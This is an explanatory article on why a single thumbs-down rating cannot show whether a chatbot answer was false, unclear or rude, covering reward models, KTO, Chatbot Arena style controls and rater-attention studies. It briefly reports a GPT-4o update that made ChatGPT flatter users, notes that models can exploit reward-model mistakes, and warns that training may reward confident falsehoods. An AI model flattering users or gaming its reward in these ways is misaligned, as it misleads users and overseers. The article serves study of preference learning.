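# Separating Wrongness from Unclarity in a Single Negative Human Rating

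## What does a thumbs-down record, and what does it leave out?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of the models' answers. A paid rater may pick the better of two answers, score an answer from one to five, or write a critique. The cheapest judgments come from ordinary users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down next to an answer. A click like this on one answer, with no reason attached, is a bare rating. Nathan Lambert calls it a single bit in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF.

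Most consumer products with generative AI features now collect this kind of feedback. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with such features and found a feedback tool in 32 of them, typically built around thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Companies also train models on these ratings, sometimes with bad results. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, one of the signals OpenAI blamed used thumbs data.

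A thumbs-down records that somebody disliked something about an answer, but not what. The answer may have been false, hard to follow, or rude.

### How a rating becomes training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text by training on a great deal of it, then fine-tune the model on good example answers. Next, the model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. The two answers and the mark make up a preference pair. People find comparing answers much easier than writing an ideal one, and for a quality like tone there may be no single correct answer.

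The next step fits a reward model. This is a second model, usually a language model with its word-predicting output layer swapped for one that produces a number. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a score *r(x, y)*. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links the scores to people's choices:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

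Here *y_w* is the winning answer, *y_l* is the losing one, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

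Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, because a model that changes too much can exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of improving.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the data with a real pair of answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, perhaps for the right name, the fuller sentence or the polite caution, but the data doesn't record the reason.

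A bare rating has no second answer to compare with, so the score alone has to set the chance of approval:

$$P(\text{thumbs-up} \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)\big)$$

In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) map a thumbs-up to 1 and a thumbs-down to 0. They prove that the resulting loss (the quantity that training reduces) is always larger than the loss of a standard method for preference pairs, so reducing it lowers an upper limit on the other. Thumbs can therefore stand in for comparisons, but a single rating also includes the effect of the question, which cancels out when two answers to the same question are compared. For example, a model that writes well and codes badly will get its thumbs-up on writing prompts and its thumbs-down on coding prompts. Jung and colleagues reweight the data to correct for this.

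The loss does not include the rater's reason for being displeased. Each thumbs-down adds −log(1 − σ(*r*)), whose slope in *r* is σ(*r*), so the push on the score depends only on how high the score already is.

A model that predicts user feedback measures whatever leads people to click. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained one to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a heart (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They warn that, used alone, it would mainly capture positive tone.

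### Training without a reward model

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) drops the separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. The method trains the language model directly on single answers with a good or bad label. For each answer it computes

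$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which is how much more probable the answer has become under the model in training, π_θ, than under a fixed reference model, π_ref. It then compares that number with a baseline *z*₀, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. A good answer earns a value of λ_D σ(β(*r*_θ − *z*₀)) and a bad one λ_U σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*_θ)), where β sets how quickly the value levels off and the two λs weight good and bad examples. Training raises the total value. The algorithm treats the baseline as fixed at each step, so a thumbs-down leaves it one thing to do: make the text of that answer less probable.

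By the usual measures, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known way of training on pairs without a separate reward model, on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) still names KTO and the method of Jung and colleagues as the two representative ways of learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer an intuition for this success. If the model makes a good answer more probable in some blunt way, its overall drift also grows, the baseline rises, and it makes no progress. So it has to learn "exactly what makes an output desirable". That seems right about what the training favours, but it is much weaker as evidence that the model learns the quality the rater cared about. Their tests were win rates under a GPT-4 judge and benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and coding, which don't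 measure which fault a model has learned to avoid. Most of the experiments also didn't use real thumbs ratings. Instead, they split preference pairs in two and labelled the winner good and the loser bad. They describe this assumption as naive, since the loser of a pair can be a sound answer.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, object that a good or bad label in KTO rests on an unknown combination of principles. They give the example of upvotes, which put the funniest comment at the top on some Reddit forums but tend to put the correct one at the top on StackExchange's mathematics site.

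### Three faults under one label

Three kinds of fault matter here. A factual error is a false or unsupported statement. An unclear answer may be true, but its wording, order or framing makes it hard to understand. An answer has a tone fault when its manner puts the reader off, regardless of its content or clarity. Product teams and researchers already make similar distinctions. The follow-up menus that Frik and colleagues examined covered topics such as accuracy and tone, and Wang and colleagues test reward models on separate yes-or-no labels for incorrect information and for awkward phrasing or formatting.

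Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude. It does. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) gives a boiling point of 212 °F at sea level and about 198 °F at 7,500 feet, because air pressure falls with height. Three possible replies:

| Reply | Fault | Rating | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No. Water boils at 212 °F wherever you are." | Factual error | Thumbs-down | Change the claim, keep the style |
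| "It is not the case that the temperature at which, pressure being less where elevation is more, boiling occurs fails to be reduced." | Unclarity | Thumbs-down | Keep the claim, rewrite the sentence |
| "Yes, it's lower, about 198 °F at 7,500 feet. Most people pick this up at school." | Tone fault | Thumbs-down | Delete the second sentence |

In the training data these are three rows with different text and the same label, 0.

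Suppose the developers take the thumbs-down on the tangled reply as a sign of error. Training then makes the reply's correct content less probable along with its tangled syntax. The label doesn't indicate which replies should become more probable instead. Some of the lost probability may go to a well-written true answer, but some may go to a false one that is easy to read, such as "No. Water boils at 212 °F wherever you are."

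The opposite mistake is to treat the false reply as badly worded. An editor, human or automatic, then adds a friendly opening and a worked example but leaves the boiling point at 212°F. This is arguably worse than doing nothing, because the error is now more pleasant to read. Water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude, so food takes longer to cook, and a cook in the mountains who trusts the edited answer may take dinner off the stove too early.

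A single thumbs-down reveals little about whether an answer was wrong or unclear, because both problems get the same label. But a reward model trains on the text of many thousands of answers, and if false ones get low ratings across many different wordings, it can learn the pattern.

The three categories also overlap. Take the sentence "Water boils faster at high altitude." University of Wyoming Extension's *High Altitude Adjusters*, a cooking guide, notes that soup at high altitude may come to a boil quickly without being especially hot, and that anything cooked in liquid takes longer. The sentence can therefore be true if it means that a pot starts to bubble sooner, but it is false if it means that boiling water cooks an egg faster. A rater who reads it the second way will report an error, while an editor who knows what the writer meant will call it unclear. Both judgments are reasonable,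 so it seems best to count such a sentence under both headings.

Ambiguity doesn't always make a sentence unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which nobody takes to mean that the same person is in every accident. An ambiguous sentence is unclear only if actual readers misunderstand it. Unclarity therefore depends partly on the reader, as does tone, whereas 212 °F is the wrong boiling point for water at 7,500 feet no matter who reads it.

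A single thumbs-down may also have to stand for many complaints, because real answers tend to have more than one thing wrong with them. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had annotators highlight what they liked and disliked in long answers from a small language model and tick their reasons. On average, the annotators marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer and ticked 3.8 reasons for each passage they highlighted.

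A thumbs-down may not be about the answer at all. When Frik and colleagues tested a feedback tool on 13 eBay users, the participants disagreed about whether the thumbs were for rating the text the system had just generated or the feature as a whole. The sample is small, but the confusion arose even when the screen showed only one piece of generated content.

### Average causes and the cause of one rating

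The question of which faults lower ratings on average is easy to confuse with the question of which fault caused a particular thumbs-down.

Courts have long had to keep such questions apart. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a case in which more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it had caused diabetes in the individual women (specific causation). The court was willing to consider general causation only for the highest dose, and it found specific causation unproven in both test cases. The individual question is hard because no event is missing from the record. The woman took the drug and developed diabetes, but it remains unknown whether the drug caused the diabetes.

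Comparing thumbs-down rates can show that tangled prose lowers ratings on average, but not which individual thumbs-downs it caused. Suppose raters give a thumbs-down to 10% of faultless replies and to 30% of tangled but otherwise similar ones. Of the thirty thumbs-downs on a hundred tangled replies, perhaps ten would have come anyway, from people in a bad mood or annoyed with the app, and we can't tell from the percentages which ten.

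Explaining a single rating means asking what the same person would have clicked if the answer had been different. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) defines cause similarly. A set of variables is a cause of an individual's outcome if setting those variables differently would change that outcome. The definition uses sets because changing one variable may not be enough. If a reply is both false and condescending, and the rater would reject it for either fault, correcting only the fact or only the tone would still leave a thumbs-down. Fixing both would change the rating, so the two faults together are a cause, but neither can be singled out as *the* cause.

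A company deciding whether to spend money on fact-checking or on better prose needs averages across many ratings. To repair one answer, or to decide what a model should learn from one thumbs-down, it needs to know what caused that rating. A reward model fitted to pooled ratings can at best estimate the averages, and we need a proof to establish how far ratings alone can determine even those.

People often explain an individual downvote by inspecting the answer and naming whatever fault they find. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) did this with 283 downvoted comments that an AI reviewer had written on research papers. A language model, given each comment and the paper's text, sorted the comments by their likely problem. The largest category was false positives, in which the reviewer had raised a problem that wasn't there. False positives were still the largest category, at 33.9%,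 after excluding one paper on which a single user had cast an unusual number of the downvotes. A manual check of 26 comments agreed with the sorting in 23 cases. These results are decent evidence of what was wrong with the comments but much weaker evidence of why people voted them down, because, as *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* acknowledges, nobody observed the users' actual reasons.

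## Can the cause be worked out from the ratings alone?

Not from thumbs alone, however many a company collects. An invented example shows why.

Suppose a chatbot's answers contain a factual error 10% of the time, unclarity 20% of the time and a tone fault 10% of the time, independently of one another. Raters don't react to every fault they meet. An error triggers a thumbs-down with probability 0.3, unclarity with probability 0.5 and a tone fault with probability 0.6, and each fault in an answer gets its own separate chance. An answer avoids a thumbs-down only if none of its faults triggers one, so the overall rate is

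$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.3)(1 - 0.2 \times 0.5)(1 - 0.1 \times 0.6) = 1 - 0.97 \times 0.90 \times 0.94 \approx 17.9\%$$

False answers get a thumbs-down 40.8% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.90 × 0.94). They make up 10% of all answers, so about 4.1% of all answers are both false and disliked. These are 23% of the disliked answers. By the same calculation, 61% of disliked answers are unclear and 36% have tone faults. The figures add up to more than 100% because some answers have more than one fault.

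These are the chances that a disliked answer contains each fault. The chances that each fault caused the thumbs-down are a bit lower, at 17%, 56% and 33%, because a false answer may have been disliked for being rude instead.

On these numbers the company should hire an editor. Now swap the numbers for error and unclarity:

| | Unclarity account | Error account |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a factual error | 10% | 20% |
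| Chance that an error triggers a thumbs-down | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Unclear answers | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that unclarity triggers a thumbs-down | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Overall thumbs-down rate | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Disliked answers that contain an error | 23% | 61% |
| Disliked answers that are unclear | 61% | 23% |

The thumbs-down rate stays the same, but error is now the 61% suspect and the company should hire a fact-checker instead.

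More ratings can't distinguish the two accounts, because both imply exactly the same rate. A million ratings would give the rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but any sequence of ratings is equally probable under both accounts. Someone who thought the accounts equally likely before the first rating should therefore still think so after the millionth. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, given the assumptions. Here the rate is identifiable but the causes are not, because there is only one equation for six unknowns.

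If many people rated each answer, the company could discover that a fifth of its answers share a fault that bothers half the raters. It still wouldn't know whether that fault was error or unclarity, because the swap leaves this pattern unchanged too.

### What the text of the answers adds

The developers also have the answers. Suppose they can recognise tangled prose but can't check facts. Under the unclarity account, tangled answers get a thumbs-down 54% of the time and other answers 9%. Under the error account, the figures are 41% and 15%. Because these figures differ, the ratings are now evidence for one account over the other.

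The developers can even recover the effect of tangled prose. Under the unclarity account, 45.6% of tangled answers avoid a thumbs-down, against 91.2% of the others. Tangled prose therefore halves an answer's chance of avoiding a thumbs-down, which matches the trigger probability of 0.5. The developers don't have to check any facts, because errors and tone faults are equally common in tangled and clear answers and cancel out when the two rates are compared.

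Regression extends this to many features at once. In the simplest reward model that Liu and colleagues describe, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Fitting this model to preference pairs amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If the features vary independently across many answers and nothing important is missing, each weight estimates its feature's average effect.

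Both conditions matter. Suppose every false answer is also tangled, so that half the tangled answers are false. The calculation above then gives 57.5% instead of 50%, because the estimate for tangled prose now includes some thumbs-downs caused by errors. Measuring errors too would fix this, as long as some tangled answers are true.

If the two faults always occur together, even measuring both doesn't separate their effects. A penalty of 2 for error and 0 for unclarity predicts the same choices as 0 for error and 2 for unclarity, or 1 for each. Liu and colleagues state that, in general, comparisons identify only those combinations of weights that change the difference in reward between two answers. Comparisons also can't identify the weight of a feature that never differs within a pair.

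### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMSYS, ranked the models with a Bradley-Terry formula that gave each model a single score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to the formula:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma \cdot z\big)$$

Here *s_A* and *s_B* are the models' scores, *z* contains the differences in style between their answers, and γ contains the weights of those differences. LMSYS measured length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted headers, bold passages and lists. It divided each difference by the two answers' total for that feature, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

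The estimated weights depended heavily on which features LMSYS included:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Lists seem to matter quite a lot when the regression leaves out length, but their weight falls by almost three-quarters when length is included. This is probably because answers with lists also tend to be long, so the regression without length attributed some of the effect of length to lists.

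Controlling for length and formatting also changed the models' rankings. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The adjusted scores don't measure substance alone, because they still reflect everything that LMSYS left out of the regression, including tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji counts and a language model's rating of tone on a five-point scale. After this change, Grok-3 dropped and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

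Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suspects that this comes from prompts such as "Roast me". If so, a harsh tone is sometimes a fault and sometimes what the user asked for, and a single weight for tone averages over both cases.

LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. For example, working through the steps of a reasoning question makes an answer longer and may also make it better. The weight on length then includes some of the effect of being right, so controlling for length removes some of the credit a model should get for correct answers.

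### Measuring the missing errors

None of the style features records whether an answer is true. In July 2026, Arena began measuring this directly for a ranking it introduced in *Factuality in the Arena*. Its software splits answers into claims and keeps those it can check on the web. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average probability wins a "factuality battle".

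Arena labelled over 2 million claims this way. Across models, it found only a weak positive correlation between factuality scores and preference scores, and most of the models that voters liked best did relatively worse as Arena gave factuality more weight.

This doesn't show that voters ignore errors, because the comparison is between models, which also differ in other ways. As Arena points out, an answer that declines to give any information contains no false claims but does badly with voters, and a long answer full of facts may win votes while introducing errors. Either pattern could hide voters' dislike of falsehood. Estimating that dislike would require regressing votes on the difference in factuality within each pair, holding style constant. Arena's new ranking instead fits one score per model to votes and factuality results together, with a default weight of 25% on factuality, so errors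 lower a model's score whether or not any voter noticed them.

The measurement is also stricter than an ordinary reader would be. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking very pedantic and notes that people would usually prefer a very informative answer that is 90% true to a nearly empty one that is 100% true.

### Discovering features in preference data

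LMSYS chose its style features in advance, whereas Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used software to discover features in seven preference datasets. For each pair of answers, they turned both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each difference using a few of 32 features. They had a language model describe each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which the feature was strong. Finally, they used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

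In the Arena data, responses with headings, lists and bold type had a 19-point higher win rate, and responses that refused the user's request had a 31-point lower one. On average, predictions based on the features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a full reward model did. In one dataset, annotators had explained their choices, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active in that pair. At least one of four randomly chosen inactive features matched 33% of the time, which suggests that the matching was fairly loose but that the features do reflect some of the annotators' stated reasons.

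A feature can correlate with rejection without being the reason for it. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The examples suggest that annotators were probably rejecting answers that strayed from the question. When someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for instance, one answer talked about renting and thrift shopping instead. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

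Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their features cause people's choices, and that a model can learn a feature from the data even if it doesn't cause them. A reward model trained on these pairs could therefore mark down an answer about home insulation for discussing sustainability, even though it's relevant there. To test what a reward model learns from such pairs, they reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena examples where the refusal feature was strongest. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

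The method has a large gap when it is used to tell wrongness from unclarity. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate those ratings and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The embeddings of "212 °F" and "198 °F", for example, are probably very similar. The features easiest to find in the text mostly concern style and topic, and an unmeasured error can still influence the weights of any features it tends to accompany.

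Another problem is that the users who judge the answers often wrote the prompts too. Someone who wants a quick fact and someone who wants a tutorial will write different prompts and prefer different answers, but the data doesn't include their goals. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) calls this unobserved confounding and recommends that developers deliberately vary the hidden factors when they collect data, since changing the model's architecture can only partly solve the problem. LMSYS likewise hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Editing only one feature of an answer serves the same purpose.

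### A rater who never checked the facts

So far the examples have assumed that a rater's reaction to an error reveals how much the rater minds errors. But a rater who never checks a fact may give a false answer a thumbs-up and still care a great deal about truth. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds this possibility into the formula for choosing between answers A and B:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{A chosen})}{P(\text{B chosen})} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

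Δ is how much better than B a rater who has taken in everything relevant would judge A to be. β is attention, a number that is zero or more and scales the effect of Δ on the choice. η is a default, meaning any pull toward one answer that is unrelated to Δ, such as from its format or its position on the screen. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which η is 0 and β is the same for every pair.

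The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. Xing treats the formula as a simplified model motivated by the theory and doesn't claim to derive it in full.

Xing then proves that reward, attention and defaults can't be separated using comparison probabilities alone. The proposition assumes that the data records only what people chose, not how they chose it, and that attention and defaults may differ from pair to pair. The one-line proof is that any rewards and levels of attention reproduce the data exactly if each pair's default is set to the observed log odds minus βΔ.

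Take two of the earlier replies about boiling water, the false one that is easy to read and the true one that is badly tangled. Suppose 75% of raters choose the false one, which corresponds to log odds of 1.1 in its favour. At least three stories fit:

| What happened | Attention β | Value of the false reply minus the true one, Δ | Default toward the false reply, η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters checked, and clarity mattered more to them | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
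| Raters half-checked, and smooth prose swayed them | 0.5 | −2 | 2.1 |
| Nobody checked, and smooth prose swayed them | 0 | −3 | 1.1 |

In every row, η + βΔ is 1.1, so a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these choices scores the false reply 1.1 points higher. This is what raters would want on reflection only when they checked and preferred clarity. When nobody checked, the −3 could be any number, because the choices contain no information about it.

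The theorem is arguably unsurprising, because almost any account will fit anything when the default can be set freely for every pair. Xing's own results show how much depends on this freedom. If all defaults are zero, the rewards have to agree with the majority in every pair that people compared, and only the sizes of the gaps remain open. Real defaults surely aren't arbitrary, since a liking for smooth prose probably works in much the same way across thousands of pairs.

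But such a regular default may be worse in practice. If attention is constant and each answer has a fixed pull *b*, the fitted reward is βR + *b*, where *R* is the answer's real value to an informed rater. The model then fits the choices perfectly but rewards smooth falsehoods too highly, and developers could not detect this from the fit.

An even split between raters is also ambiguous. The two replies may be equally good, or one may contain an error that no rater noticed. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". Bradley-Terry training treats both as ties, so the resulting model does not penalize the unnoticed error.

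More labels don't resolve the ambiguity, because each one gives information only about the sum η + βΔ. Even when developers know the level of attention and there are no defaults, they need more labels when attention is low. If two replies differ by one point and developers accept a 5% chance of misjudging which is better, Xing's lower bound means they need at least 4 labels when β is 1 and at least 325 when β is 0.1, while no number is enough when β is 0.

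#### How a dense answer can lose its lead

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing's example has three items, A, B and C, whose real values are 2, 1 and 0. A could be a correct but dense reply, B an easy reply with a small mistake, and C an easy reply that is plainly wrong. Raters struggle to compare A with the other two, so it beats each of them only 60% of the time. B and C are easy to compare, and B wins 88% of the time.

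With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives C a score of 0, A about 0.98 and B about 1.11. B, which contains the mistake, scores higher than A, the correct reply, although most raters who compared the two directly chose A. B's score is high mainly because raters preferred it to C by such a wide margin. A ranks below B because it is unclear, even though nothing in the example penalizes unclarity directly.

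Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. If a single score per model could explain the votes, the log odds around any loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, would add up to zero apart from noise. Patterns that no set of scores could explain made up 4.2% of the variation, against an average of 2.5% from noise alone, a gap that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.008). Single scores therefore fit this data closely but not exactly. Uneven attention could explain the mismatch, but so could the pooling of votes from many users and prompts, which can also create loops.

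### What would restore identification

According to Xing, developers need more than passively observed choices. They could justify restrictions on attention and defaults, record how people choose, or get raters to pay more attention.

Response times are the easiest of these to collect. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. That is still very little, and judging bars is very different from judging answers. A rater who never checks facts might also respond quickly, so a hidden error could look like an easy comparison.

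Raising raters' attention seems more promising for factual errors. Suppose the developers show raters a reliable source on boiling points, which raises β by 1 and changes nothing else. If raters had already checked and preferred clarity, the share choosing the false reply would rise from 75% to 90%. It would fall to 29% if they had half-checked, and to 13% if nobody had checked. The developers could then tell from the direction of the change which reply is better on reflection. This works only if the source doesn't also change the default, for instance by making raters suspicious of confident prose.

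Collecting different kinds of judgments can solve other identification problems. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reports that choices between two answers can't reveal how the values people place on different answers vary together, but choices of the best of three can. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that reward differences and their scale can't in general both be recovered. Both can be recovered from some linked sets of comparisons, such as *a* with *b*, *b* with *c* and *a* with *c*, if the margin for each comparison is known in advance. Neither method shows whether a low-scoring answer was false or unclear.

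### What preference learning recovers

The ranking of the dense reply came out reversed even though training had found the best fit available. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain what that fit is in general. They argue that preference pairs encode only the probability that people prefer one answer to another for a given prompt. If no Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these probabilities exactly, training finds the closest match, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

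An exact match is possible if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come from two separate pools and chance alone decides which winner meets which loser. The right score for an answer is then

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where *p*₊ is how often the answer turns up among the winners and *p*₋ how often among the losers. An answer that is three times as common among winners scores log 3, or about 1.1, whether it won because it was accurate or because it read well.

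Pukdee and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry formula on artificial data that no Bradley-Terry scores could match. After 131,072 comparisons, the model's predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for data that scores could match. In both cases the scores were close to the best available, so most of the remaining gap came from the formula.

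They also show that the amount of data needed depends on how far apart the answers' scores are and on what they call connectivity. Connectivity is high when the training pairs differ in all the ways that matter for the answers the reward model will judge later. Correlated faults can lower it. Suppose error and unclarity vary equally, and are correlated by ρ in the training pairs but independent in later answers. For a simple weighted score, connectivity is then proportional to 1 − ρ, and the upper bound on the squared error grows as 1/(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.9 makes the bound ten times as large as it would be with no correlation.

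A correlation between wrongness and unclarity in the rated answers does little harm if later answers have the same correlation, because a reward model can then predict ratings well without separating the effects of the two faults. It becomes dangerous when training pushes the language model toward combinations that were rare in the data, such as falsehoods in excellent prose.

Connectivity seems to matter in real datasets too. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested the models on general-purpose questions from one of the four, UltraFeedback, using labels from a stronger reward model. Pairs from HH-RLHF, which has many safety-related comparisons, gave 74% accuracy. Pairs from a Reddit dataset gave 78%, even though their scores were closer together, and had more than four times the connectivity of the HH-RLHF pairs. UltraFeedback's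 own pairs did best, at 82%.

The cleanest training pair for isolating a cause is an answer and an edited copy with one fault repaired. But Pukdee and colleagues say that data made by editing a losing answer into a winning one may not suit the Bradley-Terry model, because the winner then depends on the loser. Developers can still use such pairs to measure how often people prefer the repaired version, but they should be more careful about turning those preferences into a single score for each answer.

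## Can raters themselves tell a false answer from an unclear one?

Developers who can't work out the cause of a bad rating can ask raters about accuracy and clarity separately. This only helps if raters notice false statements and don't let one fault influence how they rate another. In experiments, people recruited online often fail at both. Experts notice more errors, but they still mark true answers down for accuracy when the grammar is bad.

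### Ten kinds of error

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. Raters marked whether each text was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, badly formatted or off topic, whether it refused a reasonable request, and whether it claimed opinions or abilities that a chatbot lacks. They also marked whether it stated something false, misrepresented the request or contradicted itself.

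A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, which kept the list of errors from influencing their scores. When the error-checkers also gave overall scores, theirs followed the errors more closely.

Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten kinds had a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered scores most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less.

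People may have missed the factual errors, like the inattentive raters in Xing's account, so the low weight doesn't show that they don't mind such errors.

The regression also can't compare wrongness with unclarity, because the list of errors has no entry for unclarity. Hosking and colleagues started from a longer list and dropped ease of understanding as too subjective. The closest remaining category is bad grammar and spelling, which raters found in fewer than 1% of the texts.

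### A good answer under the wrong prompt

To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these answers lower than the ones next to them over 97% of the time.

The misplaced answers also tested whether raters could distinguish one fault from another. Moving an answer to another prompt makes it irrelevant, but no more repetitive or self-contradictory. The instructions asked raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google regardless of the request, and to pass an answer on factuality if it was correct but irrelevant. Raters still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced answers, though not more problems with repetition, refusal or formatting.

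Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly decide an answer is bad and then become more inclined to find errors in it. But even a careful rater could find new factual errors, because "It holds two litres" may be true of the kettle in the original prompt and false of the teapot in the new one. Whether an answer contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt, so the extra contradictions are better evidence that one fault affected the rating of another.

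### Errors in confident answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Because this could change how many errors the answers really contained, the three researchers also checked a sample of 300 themselves. These are the shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Manner of the answer | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
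|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The confident answers had the most errors and the cautious answers the fewest, but the crowdworkers marked the reverse. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The percentages are rough because the researchers used a small sample and knew what they were testing. But the gap for confident answers is more than tenfold, which is hard to attribute to noise. The absence of a marked error is especially weak evidence of accuracy when the answer sounds confident.

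Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues can't say whether a confident manner raises the scores or good answers seem more confident. If a confident manner raises the scores, training on them will make models more assertive and their errors harder for raters to spot.

They also varied how complex the language was, which is as close as the study comes to unclarity. Complex language didn't seem to put raters off, since its correlation with quality was 0.53. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.4% of the answers in complex language and 5.1% of those in simple language, while the researchers found them in 18.6% and 25.0%, respectively. Technical vocabulary can be clear to the right reader, so this isn't a test of unclear writing.

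These experiments used models from 2023. Today's models make fewer crude mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so it isn't obvious that raters now catch a larger share. Crowdworkers can still be very inattentive. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that only 24% of them passed an attention check designed to be easy to see, despite screening, pilot rounds and a bonus for passing. The texts were long, which probably made it harder to concentrate than in the experiments with short answers.

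### Planted errors and planted bad grammar

Researchers who evaluate machine translation often ask raters to score adequacy (whether a translation preserves the original's meaning) and fluency (whether it reads well) separately. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) applied this idea to chatbot answers and tested it by planting faults in them.

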